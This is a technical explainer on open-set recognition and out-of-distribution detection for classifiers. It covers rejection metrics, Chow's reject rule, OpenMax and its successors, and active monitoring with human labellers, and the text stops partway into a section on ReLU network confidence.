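# Rejecting unknown classes: open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and monitors that ask for labels

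## Known classes, unknown classes and how rejection is measured

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one class from a list. Its developers fix the list before training and supply labelled examples of each class. The classes on the list are called known classes, and all others are unknown classes. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so it assigns an input from an unknown class to a known one. Two lines of research, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, aim to make classifiers reject such inputs. Active monitoring adds a person who supplies the true labels of some inputs while the classifier is in use.

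The system in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* learned from photographs of the back of the eye covering nine retinal conditions. If a patient has a tenth condition, a standard network still computes one number for each of the nine, and the softmax function turns these numbers into nine probabilities that add up to 1. The network then outputs the condition with the largest probability. Even if all nine probabilities were equal, at about 11% each, it would still output one of the nine conditions.

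In practice the network usually gives one condition a high probability, because softmax exponentiates its inputs. If one input is 5 higher than each of the other eight, its condition gets 95%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier, given random noise, assigned its top digit an average probability of 91%. A high probability is therefore no evidence that the correct answer was among the network's options.

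The remedy is to add "unknown" to the classes a classifier can output. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) does this in an electronic nose for diseased oak seedlings. The retinal system does something similar with an uncertainty score, and a high score prompts a manual check.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Open-set recognition, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, means classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from unknown ones. OOD detection means identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. In most work on classifiers, "different source" means "different class", so OOD detection is nearly the same task as open-set recognition. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as one group and flags departures from it, without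 distinguishing the normal classes. Misclassification detection, which Hendrycks and Gimpel studied alongside OOD detection, means identifying inputs the classifier gets wrong, including inputs from known classes.

The table shows how the four differ when applied to the same scans. It assumes that "healthy" is one of the known classes and that the anomaly detector treats healthy eyes as normal.

| The scan shows | Open-set recognition | OOD detection | Anomaly detection | Misclassification detection |
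| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a healthy eye, classified correctly | name the class | accept | accept | accept |
| a known disease, classified correctly | name the class | accept | flag | accept |
| a known disease, mistaken for another known one | name the right class | accept | flag | flag |
| a disease absent from training | reject | reject | flag | outside the task |

Recognising an unseen class is a different problem from rejecting it as unknown. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) withheld the labels of six chest X-ray findings, including goitre and scoliosis, and then tested whether models could identify them. The organisers call this "open-world generalization", but a model that rejected all six as unknown would have failed the test.

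Yang and colleagues find three differences between open-set recognition and OOD detection, mostly matters of convention. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers treat a whole dataset as known and draw the unknowns from other datasets. Open-set researchers discourage extra training data, but some OOD methods train on examples from outside the known classes. OOD detection also covers more kinds of learning task. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) judge that the boundary between the two has "effectively disappeared" for models such as CLIP, which match images to text. CLIP's training data may well have included the supposedly unknown classes, so an input is out-of-distribution only in the sense that it fits none of the class names the user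 typed in.

Terms for classes absent from training are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report that open-set researchers call them "unknown unknown classes". The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) puts the basic open-set setting under "known unknowns", because the designer knows such classes exist. The term "unknown class" is sufficient for both.

### New classes and changed appearance

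An input can differ from the training data because its class is new, usually called semantic shift, or because a known class looks different, usually called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift, while a car at night is a covariate shift because the system still has the correct label, though it may fail to choose it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a dog in a raincoat with a fox. A classifier of dogs and cats has no correct label for the fox, however much it looks like a dog.

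The formal definitions are less settled than the examples. Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), which also changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), because pictures of a new class are new inputs. Wang and colleagues first define it as a shift that leaves P(X) unchanged, which hardly fits their own bicycle example. Their later definition works better. It divides the attributes of an image into those that determine its class and those that can vary without changing it. Semantic shift is a change in the first group, and covariate shift is a change in the second.

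Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a detector should not reject a known class because it looks different. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and rejecting it discards an answer the classifier might have got right. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies the same view in a test on COVID images, where positive cases from two other sources still count as known. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want answers only on inputs just like the training data. Both positions are reasonable, but they need different detectors, and existing detectors do not distinguish well between a known class that looks different and a new class. Most of those that Zhang and colleagues tried became much worse at telling known from unknown once the known images included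 altered ones.

Unknown classes are also described as near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the known ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of apples and bottles as near, and handwritten digits and textures as far. Sources define the two terms differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near unknowns differ from the known classes only in class, while far unknowns also differ obviously in style. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades unknowns by the amount of covariate shift alone. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied to sort by meaning, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well detectors did on them. This is practical, but it means that near unknowns on ImageNet are harder to detect by definition.

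### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector gives each input a score, a single number that is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The detector accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it; each rejection is called an alarm. Some studies, including Zhang and colleagues' and the electronic-nose study, reverse the score, so that a high number means the input is unfamiliar.

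Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to brain recordings in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. They treated four common types of epileptic seizure as known and four rare types as unknown. They set the threshold at the 5th percentile of scores for known-type seizures from patients used for neither training nor testing, so 5% of those seizures fell below it. This method needs no examples of unknown classes, so it can be used when nobody has anticipated what those classes will be. However, it doesn't measure how many unknown inputs will be accepted as known.

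A handful of measures describe how well a detector does:

- The true-acceptance rate is the share of known-class inputs that the detector accepts.
- The false-acceptance rate is the share of unknown-class inputs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates or leave them where they are.
- FPR95 is the false-acceptance rate at the threshold where the true-acceptance rate is 95%.
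- AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the two rates against each other over all thresholds, is the chance that a random known-class input scores higher than a random unknown-class one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- Alarm precision is the share of alarms in which the input really did come from an unknown class.

None of these shows whether an accepted input is then classified correctly. On the seizure data, the classifier often chose the wrong class. Its accuracy on known types averaged between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on which types it had trained on. The best of seven scores reached a mean AUROC of 0.66 on the rare types. At a threshold that accepted 10% of the unknown recordings, the system accepted and correctly classified only 26% of the known ones.

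Bakhtiarvand and colleagues also removed each common seizure type from training in turn and used it as the unknown. AUROC then fell to between 0.54 and 0.58, barely above chance, and even that margin may partly reflect unfamiliar patients rather than unfamiliar seizures. When they held out generalised non-specific seizures, one score had an AUROC of 0.60 on patients new to the system, but only 0.51 on patients whose other seizures had been in the training data.

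### A worked example

Suppose the scores of known-class inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The threshold that accepts 95% of them lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, at 2.355.

If the scores of far unknowns follow N(0,1), the acceptance threshold is 2.355 standard deviations above their mean, and about 0.9% are accepted. If the scores of near unknowns follow N(2,1), the same threshold is only 0.355 standard deviations above their mean, and about 36% are accepted. The true-acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so a developer with only known-class data could not tell them apart.

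AUROC makes the harder case look better than it is. It is 0.998 for the far unknowns and 0.92 for the near ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they call debatable, rates anything above 0.90 as "excellent", yet more than a third of the near unknowns pass. The same happens with real detectors. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports an AUROC of 0.91 and an FPR95 of 45.6% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on shrunken photographs from another collection, with the largest softmax probability as the score.

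Alarm precision depends on how common unknowns are, which neither figure includes. If the detector receives 1,000 inputs, 950 known and 50 near unknowns, it rejects about 48 of the known inputs (5%) and 32 of the unknowns (64%). Only 32 of the roughly 80 alarms, about 40%, are therefore correct, and the other 18 unknowns are given known labels.

| Per 1,000 inputs, 50 of them unknown | Far unknowns, N(0,1) | Near unknowns, N(2,1) |
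| --- | --- | --- |
| False-acceptance rate | 0.9% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Unknown inputs rejected | 49.5 | 32 |
| Known inputs rejected | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Alarm precision | 51% | 40% |

Even for the nearly perfect detector, half the alarms are false, because 5% of the many known inputs is about as many as all of the few unknown ones. If only 5 inputs in 1,000 were near unknowns, alarm precision would drop to 6%, while AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same.

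This is why Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly precision averaged over all thresholds. In one of their tests, the unknowns were photographs of scenes and made up 67% of the inputs; AUROC was 0.95 and AUPR was 0.97. In another, the unknowns were news stories on two subjects absent from training and made up 4.5% of the inputs; AUROC was still 0.92, but AUPR was 0.56. Benchmarks in which at least half the inputs are unknowns therefore overstate how often an operator's alarms will be correct when unknowns are rare.

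The meaning of FPR95, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", depends on which class is called positive. Liang and colleagues call known-class inputs positive, so a false positive is an unknown that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues call unknown-class inputs positive, so their FPR95, read literally, is the share of known inputs rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknowns. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but FPR95 need not be. The two FPR95 values match in the example above because both groups have the same spread. If the near unknowns had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, FPR95 would be 43% under the convention of Liang and colleagues and 90% under the other. The term "false-acceptance rate" avoids the ambiguity because it makes clear that the error is accepting an unknown input.

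### Passive detection and active monitoring

Everything so far describes passive detection. The developer has labelled examples of the known classes, and sometimes examples from outside them, and fixes the score and threshold before use. During use, the system makes a decision on each input but receives no true labels. An operator can still count alarms. If no unknown classes are present, 1,000 inputs should produce around 50 alarms, so 79 would suggest that something had changed. The operator cannot tell from the count whether a new disease or a new camera caused the increase, or which of the 79 patients had the new disease.

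Active monitoring sends some inputs to a labeller, such as a doctor, during use and updates the monitor or the classifier with the answers. Monitoring is active only if it includes this update, so a retinal system that passes doubtful scans to a doctor and then carries on unchanged is passive. Yang and colleagues describe a related task, open-world recognition, in which a system detects novel images, labels them as new classes and continues learning.

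An active monitor can get a label only after the input has arrived, so on the first cases of a new disease it has no more information than a passive one. Labels also cost money, and the labeller's time limits how many the monitor can request, so what it can find out depends on which inputs it sends. If it sends all 79 alarms, the labels show that about 32 were real and provide that many examples of whatever is new, but they give no information about the 18 unknowns among the 921 accepted inputs.

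To find those, the monitor has to use part of the budget to label inputs that raised no alarm. An audit sample, drawn at random from the accepted inputs, gives an unbiased estimate of how many unknowns are being accepted. Methods that guarantee a limit on false acceptance also need labels that can reveal such misses. But small audits find few unknowns. Only about 2% of the accepted inputs here are unknown, so a random sample of 50 would contain one on average, and none more than a third of the time.

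## From the reject option to open-set recognition, 1957 to 2016

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name one, and in 1970 he analysed how it makes fewer errors as it rejects more inputs. Chow's rule handles inputs that could belong to more than one known class. Researchers developed a different approach for inputs that belong to no known class between 1994 and 2016.

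### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, which might represent the time a clerk spends reading the character instead. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, while the loss from rejecting is always d. The machine should therefore reject when 1 − p > d, which means when p < 1 − d.

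With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If a character is an O with probability 0.7 and a Q with probability 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 for answering O and 0.2 for rejecting, so the machine should reject. If the probability of an O is 0.9, the expected loss for answering O is 0.1, so the machine should answer. Raising d to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.6, and the machine should then answer in both cases. With two classes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so a machine with d above 0.5 never rejects.

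No other rule has a lower expected loss, as long as the probabilities are right and the true class is one of the known classes. An input from an unknown class does not meet the second condition. Bayes' rule computes the probability of a class by multiplying how common the class is by how often it produces such an input, then dividing by the sum of these products over all known classes. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if such an input is very rare in every known class.

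Suppose a measurement follows N(0,1) in class A and N(4,1) in class B, and the two classes are equally common. At a measurement of 2, each class has probability 0.5, and Chow's rule rejects. With d = 0.2, it rejects only measurements between 1.65 and 2.35. At a measurement of 10, the probability of class A is about 1 in 80 trillion, so the rule accepts the measurement as class B, although 10 is six standard deviations above the mean of B and ten above the mean of A.

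Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) proposed estimating the density of the known data at each input, which is the sum that Bayes' rule divides by, and rejecting inputs where it is low. In the example, the density is about 3 billionths at 10 and 0.054 at 2. A threshold between these densities rejects the measurement at 10 and accepts the one at 2. Chow's rule does the reverse, so a system that faces both problems needs both tests. However, density becomes much harder to estimate as the number of measurements grows, and an image has at least one for every pixel.

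Later work on selective classification, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener's in 2010 and Geifman and El-Yaniv's on deep networks in 2017, continued to study Chow's problem. This work describes a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. With enough labelled data, a developer can choose a threshold that very probably keeps the selective risk below a set limit. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as that data, so it does not cover inputs from new classes. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes open-set recognition from classification with a reject option because the latter assumes that every test input belongs to a known class.

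### Open space

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined the open-set problem for the first time in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They started with the linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. If the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, the SVM labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data, and that may well include a raccoon.

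They call the region far from all training examples open space. A classifier has no evidence for any label there, so Scheirer and colleagues treat all points in it alike and measure the risk of a classifier f by volume:

R_O(f) = (volume of open space that f accepts) ÷ (volume of all space that f accepts)

Both volumes count only points inside one very large ball, because the ratio would otherwise involve infinite volumes. In two dimensions, suppose the training examples of a class fill the upper half of a disc of radius 1, and the large ball is a disc of radius 10 with the same centre. A linear classifier that accepts everything above the centre line accepts an area of 157, of which only 1.57 contains training data, so its open space risk is 0.99.

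More dimensions make this worse. One of the image descriptions that Scheirer and colleagues used has 3,780 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a ball has less than a quadrillionth of the volume of one whose radius is 1% larger. Nearly all the space that a linear classifier accepts is therefore open space.

Open-set recognition, in their definition, means finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

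where R_E is the error on the training examples, which include some from other known classes, and λ sets its weight. Each term prevents a failure that the other allows. Training error alone permits the half-plane above. Open space risk alone permits a classifier that accepts a tiny region around one training example and rejects nearly every other member of the class.

The ratio depends on how much open space a classifier accepts, not on where unknown inputs fall, because nobody knows their distribution. This is a serious limitation for near unknowns. A wolf whose features lie among those of the training dogs is not in open space, so R_O doesn't count the error of accepting it. Scheirer and colleagues present the ratio as one possible definition and note that more precise ones would need assumptions about the unknown classes.

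### The 1-vs-Set machine

Their own classifier, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second plane to a linear SVM. Training starts by fitting an ordinary SVM and scoring each training example by its distance from the boundary. The algorithm then places one plane at the lowest score of the class of interest and a parallel plane at the highest. The classifier accepts only inputs in the slab between them, so it rejects a raccoon that scores far higher than any of the training dogs.

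The algorithm then moves each of the two planes from one training score to the next, looking for the lowest total of training error and risk. The main part of the risk is w/s + s/w, where w is the width of the slab and s is the spread of the class's training examples. The first term penalises a slab that is too wide, and the second penalises one that is too narrow. The sum is 2 when w = s and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half as wide as s. Two optional settings let the user loosen or tighten the planes.

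The second plane reduces the accepted space but leaves it infinite. In the two-dimensional example, a strip of width 1 that just contains the training data has an area of about 20 inside the disc of radius 10, so its open space risk is 0.92, compared with 0.99 for the half-plane. In a disc of radius 100 the strip's risk is 0.992, and it approaches 1 as the disc grows. Scheirer and colleagues state that a slab's risk goes to zero as the ball grows, which is true of the slab's share of the whole ball but not of the ratio they defined. Geng and colleagues also point out that a slab is unbounded and so still has open space risk.

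The experiments nevertheless showed a benefit. Scheirer and colleagues trained on Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and took the negative test images from ImageNet. In the smaller of two tests, a classifier learned one class from 70 images of it and 14 images of each of five other classes. It then had to find 30 new images of its class among 435 images from 87 other classes. The larger test had 6,330 negative images from 211 classes.

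Accuracy is a poor measure here. A classifier that finds 1 of 100 positive images and rejects 100,000 negative ones is 99.9% accurate. Scheirer and colleagues instead used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's images that the classifier accepts). On this measure, the 1-vs-Set machine beat ordinary linear SVMs by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison. All the two-class methods got worse as the number of negative classes in training fell from 30 to 3, but the 1-vs-Set machine accepted far fewer wrong images than the others.

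To compare such tests, they defined the openness of a problem as 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes)), where target classes are the ones to identify. A fully closed problem has an openness of 0. Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give negative values. With 10 training classes, 15 test classes and 3 target classes, it gives −0.05. Replacing the number of target classes with the number of training classes gives 0.11.

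### Probabilities that fade with distance

Scheirer, Jain and Boult proposed the compact abating probability in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014) to make the accepted region finite. It is a probability of class membership that falls towards zero as an input moves away from the training data. In its summary *Open Vision*, the UCCS VAST Lab, which developed the model, credits it with showing how a threshold can control open space risk. For example, if the probability at distance r from the nearest training example can't exceed e^(−r), a threshold of 0.05 rejects everything more than 3 units away. The accepted region then lies within balls of radius 3 around the training examples, so its volume is finite.

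A model of this kind must specify how quickly the probability falls at the edge of a class, but most training examples are near the middle and carry little information about that. Extreme value theory addresses the edge directly. It shows that the largest of many independent measurements, suitably rescaled, can tend only towards one of three families of distributions, largely regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed, much as averages tend towards a normal distribution. When the measurements have a finite upper limit, the family is the Weibull. A developer can therefore fit a curve to the few most extreme scores without knowing the shape of the rest. The theory is exact only as the number of measurements approaches infinity, so a fit to a few dozen scores is an approximation.

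The Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM, combines these ideas in two stages. A one-class SVM, trained only on examples of the class itself, first rejects any input whose estimated probability of membership is below a small threshold. An ordinary two-class SVM then scores the rest. One Weibull curve, fitted to the class's own scores near the boundary, converts this score into a probability of inclusion. Another, fitted to the nearest scores of the other classes, gives the probability that the input is not one of those. The W-SVM multiplies the two probabilities, so an input with values of 0.9 and 0.2 gets only 0.18 because it resembles both the class and something else.

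Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, used only the inclusion half. They call its output an "unnormalized" probability, meaning the values for different classes need not add up to 1. This removes the fault in the earlier example, because classes A and B can both have a probability near zero at a measurement of 10.

### OpenMax, step by step

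In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), Bendale and Boult applied the same approach to deep networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function in a trained network. It works on the activation vector, the list of class scores that softmax would turn into probabilities.

An activation vector contains more than the winning class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish, and leaves those of birds and baseballs low. Bendale and Boult's hypothesis is that each class has a fairly consistent pattern of this kind, and that an unknown input which gets a high score for "hammerhead" will often lack the rest of the pattern. OpenMax tests for the pattern in five steps:

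1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. In the ImageNet experiment these were the largest 20 for each class.
3. For a new image, take the α classes with the highest activations. For the class at rank i, use the fitted Weibull to find c_i, the probability that a typical extreme distance is smaller than this image's distance from the class mean. Multiply the activation by ω_i = 1 − c_i(α − i)/α, so that the correction is strongest for the top class.
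4. Add up the activation that step 3 removed, and make it the activation of a new "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to the known classes and the unknown class together. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

The formula printed in the paper has 1 − c_i instead of c_i, which would shrink the activations of images close to the class mean. The version above follows the paper's text, which uses the cumulative Weibull probability.

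In a network with ten classes and α = 10, an image might have activations of 10 for baseball, 4 for hammerhead and 0 for everything else, so softmax gives baseball 99.7%. If the image is far from both class means, with c = 0.95 for baseball and 0.9 for hammerhead, the multipliers are 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which reduce the activations to 1.45 and 1.12. The 11.43 removed from the two classes goes to the unknown class, which then has a probability above 99.9%. If the image were close to the baseball mean, with c = 0.05 for baseball and still 0.9 for hammerhead, baseball would keep an activation of 9.55, the unknown class would get 3.33, and the probability of baseball would still be 99.7%.

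The last step applies Chow's rule again, with the threshold ε. Bendale and Boult keep it because an unknown species of shark may have an activation vector close to the mean vector of a known species. Distance from that mean would then not show that the species is unknown, but the activations might be low enough for the image to fail the probability test.

### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition that classified about 57% of new images correctly. Their 80,000 test images were 50,000 from the known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that the organisers had dropped after the 2010 competition, and 15,000 fooling images. Fooling images are synthetic patterns that people can't recognise, made by adjusting an image until a network assigns it to a class with near certainty.

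OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold (4.3 percentage points), and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. Its F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set machine using the same activations.

Half of the unknown images are fooling images, which OpenMax is especially good at rejecting. In one example, softmax gave a fooling image a probability of 1.00 for baseball, and OpenMax reduced it to 0.00. For a photograph of rocks that the network also classified as a baseball, the probability rose from 0.15 to 0.17. The results differ because the process of making a fooling image raises the score of one class without reproducing the scores of related classes, so the activation vector lies far from the class mean. Photographs of real but unknown objects don't have this mismatch, so the overall gain probably overstates the benefit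 for them.

Bendale and Boult recommend choosing α, ε and the number of extreme distances by trying combinations on training images plus a sample of open-set images, so tuning also requires some unknown images. They did not use fooling images to choose ε.

### What the proof establishes

Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk. The Weibull probability rises as an activation vector moves away from the class mean, which makes membership in the class less probable. They then apply two theorems from their 2015 work on open-world recognition to conclude that a threshold on the unknown probability limits the risk. Softmax lacks this property, since raising one activation far enough always brings the probability of its class close to 100%.

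The proof doesn't account for negative activations, which networks do produce. For example, the same ten-class network might give baseball an activation of 5 and each of the other nine classes −100. This vector can be so far from every class mean that all the c values are practically 1. Baseball then keeps an activation of 0.5. The unknown class receives 4.5 from baseball and a share of the negative activations, for a total of −355.5. OpenMax accepts the image as a baseball with a probability of almost 100%, and making the −100s more negative raises that probability further. The theorem therefore needs another condition, for instance that activations can't be negative.

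Even with that condition, the bound applies to activation vectors, not images, and many different images can produce the same vector. If a network measured only redness, for example, a narrow range of redness would be a bounded region of its feature space but would contain pictures of almost anything. Bendale and Boult chose to measure risk in feature space because distance between pixels is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. Adversarial images, which differ from real photographs by nearly invisible changes, illustrate the problem. OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead shark altered so that the network classified it as a scuba diver. Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to miss a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two sharks have similar activation patterns.

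Bounded risk also does not imply a low false-acceptance rate. The theorem holds wherever unknown classes fall, even if all of them fall inside the accepted region. The false-acceptance rate depends on the network's features, and measuring it requires tests with unknown classes.

### Descendants of OpenMax

By 2025 members of the same research group had stopped using extreme value theory for this purpose. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report that, in practice, a fit to a few extreme examples is sensitive to mislabelled images, its settings take a lot of computation to tune, and reducing a long list of features to one distance loses information. Their method, also called GHOST, uses the features from the layer just before the class scores. For each class, it stores the mean and standard deviation of every feature across correctly classified training images. For a new image,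 it adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from its mean for the predicted class, and divides the top class score by this sum.

If one feature of a class has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has one of 2, a deviation of 1 counts as 10 standard deviations in the first and 0.5 in the second. Ordinary distance would treat the two alike. GHOST has no tail size, distance measure or other setting to choose.

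On NINCO, a set of images selected to contain no ImageNet class, GHOST reached an AUROC of 0.91 and an FPR95 of 47% with a large vision transformer, compared with 0.83 and 65% for the largest softmax probability. GHOST's performance also varied less from class to class. With an older network, DenseNet-121, its AUROC advantage on NINCO was smaller (0.82 against 0.79), and on one other test set GHOST did slightly worse than the largest class score alone.

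Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether the features are normally distributed and rejected normality for 2.79% of the 1.28 million combinations of class and feature in the transformer. They consider that rate consistent with chance at 95% confidence. However, their procedure limits the probability of even one false rejection, so about 35,700 rejections mean that many of the distributions are not normal. The method evidently works even when the features are not exactly normal.

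Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) introduced COSTARR, which addresses a different loss of information. A network computes each class score by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the products. If a feature has a value of 50 and a weight of 0.001, it adds only 0.05 to the score, even if no member of the class ever has a value near 50. COSTARR joins the features and the weighted products into one long vector, compares its direction with the average for the predicted class, and multiplies the similarity by the rescaled class score.

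Their main measure was accuracy on known and unknown images together, at a threshold chosen beforehand on separate images of both kinds. On NINCO, COSTARR scored 0.788 with Hiera-H, a recent transformer, compared with 0.758 for PostMax, the previous best method, and 0.744 for softmax. With another network, ConvNeXtV2-H, its lead over PostMax was only 0.001. The weighted products seem to contribute little. When Rabinowitz and colleagues based the similarity on the features alone and left out the class score, a related measure on Hiera-H fell only from 0.812 to 0.809.

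Their main comparisons leave out OpenMax, which they judge not much better than a good ordinary classifier. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, compared OpenMax with GHOST, but not with COSTARR. They treat open-set recognition as two stages, training a network and then scoring its outputs. They combined five training methods with five scores. Their three ImageNet tests, P1 to P3, use increasingly similar known and unknown classes. CIFAR+50 is a small test with 4 known and 50 unknown classes. Their version of OpenMax compares the directions of feature vectors, and they tuned its settings separately for each network.

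| AUROC | P1 | P2 | P3 | CIFAR+50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, largest softmax probability | 0.953 | 0.801 | 0.864 | 0.916 |
| Ordinary training, OpenMax | 0.987 | 0.834 | 0.864 | 0.927 |
| Ordinary training, largest class score | 0.985 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.945 |
| Ordinary training, GHOST | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.918 |
| Extra "unknown" class in training, OpenMax | 0.987 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.969 |
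| Extra "unknown" class in training, GHOST | 0.995 | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.979 |

With ordinary training, GHOST beats OpenMax on all three ImageNet tests and loses to it narrowly on CIFAR+50. The largest class score, which needs no fitting, beats OpenMax on every test except P1. On P3, OpenMax does no better than softmax.

The methods in the last two rows change the training stage. They give the network one additional output and train that output on images from extra classes, which are separate from both the known classes and the unknown classes in the test. Bendale and Boult had doubted this approach because nobody can collect examples of everything unknown. It still helps, because the extra images change the network's features and the scores of the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues ignore the additional output when they compute the score, so the benefit does not come from that output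 detecting unknowns.

Other ways of using extra images can do harm. ObjectoSphere trains a network to give these images feature vectors of almost zero length. If the images resemble a known class, the vectors of that class shrink too, which van den Bergh and colleagues call "magnitude collapse". They demonstrated it with handwritten digits as known classes and the letters a to m as extra images. A handwritten 1 is easy to confuse with an i or an l. After ordinary training, the system accepted and correctly classified 94% to 98% of the 1s, depending on the score. With ObjectoSphere, the range fell to 58% to 89%. The additional output reduced the harm, but the range was still only 67% to 95%.

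## Softmax scores and their successors, from 2016

OpenMax replaces softmax, but in 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that softmax itself provides a usable score for rejecting unknown classes. Their detector uses the largest softmax probability, so it needs no extra data or changes to the network. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their baseline "nontrivial to surpass". Most of the methods below also compute a score from a trained classifier, and each aims to fix a particular fault in the softmax score.

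### The largest softmax probability

The score works by ranking inputs, so it can be useful even when the probabilities are inaccurate. A classifier of handwritten digits gave printed letters an average top probability of 92%. It usually gave digits higher probabilities than letters, with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold of 50% would have accepted at least 84% of the letters. The threshold must therefore be set using the scores of known-class inputs.

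Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on images, text and speech:

| The classifier learned | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | photographs of scenes | 0.91 |
| handwritten digits | other handwritten characters | 0.96 |
| handwritten digits | printed letters | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 0.75 |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 0.95 |
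| positive and negative film reviews | product reviews | 0.95 |
| parts of speech in a newspaper | tweets | 0.80 |
| parts of speech in a newspaper | blog posts | 0.61 |
| English speech sounds | Chinese speech | 0.85 |
| English speech sounds | English with background noise | 0.98 to 1.00 |

Several of these tests change how the inputs look more than they introduce unknown classes. A product review is still positive or negative, and most words in a blog post are still nouns, verbs or other parts of speech that the classifier knows. The newsgroup test measures the detection of unknown classes more directly, and its AUROC is among the lowest.

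In a further speech experiment, background noise raised one classifier's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Its softmax probabilities therefore gave little sign of the noise, and the AUROC averaged 0.80 over the noisy and Chinese recordings. The softmax score reflects how hard it is to choose between the known classes, so it can miss an unfamiliar input that doesn't make that choice harder.

Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second module, trained to distinguish clean recordings from ones with artificial noise, and the average rose to 0.97. The test used noise from airports, trains and restaurants, which was not in the module's training data.

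### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that softmax can be most confident where a network has no training data. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit (the class score that goes into softmax) is a linear function of the input.

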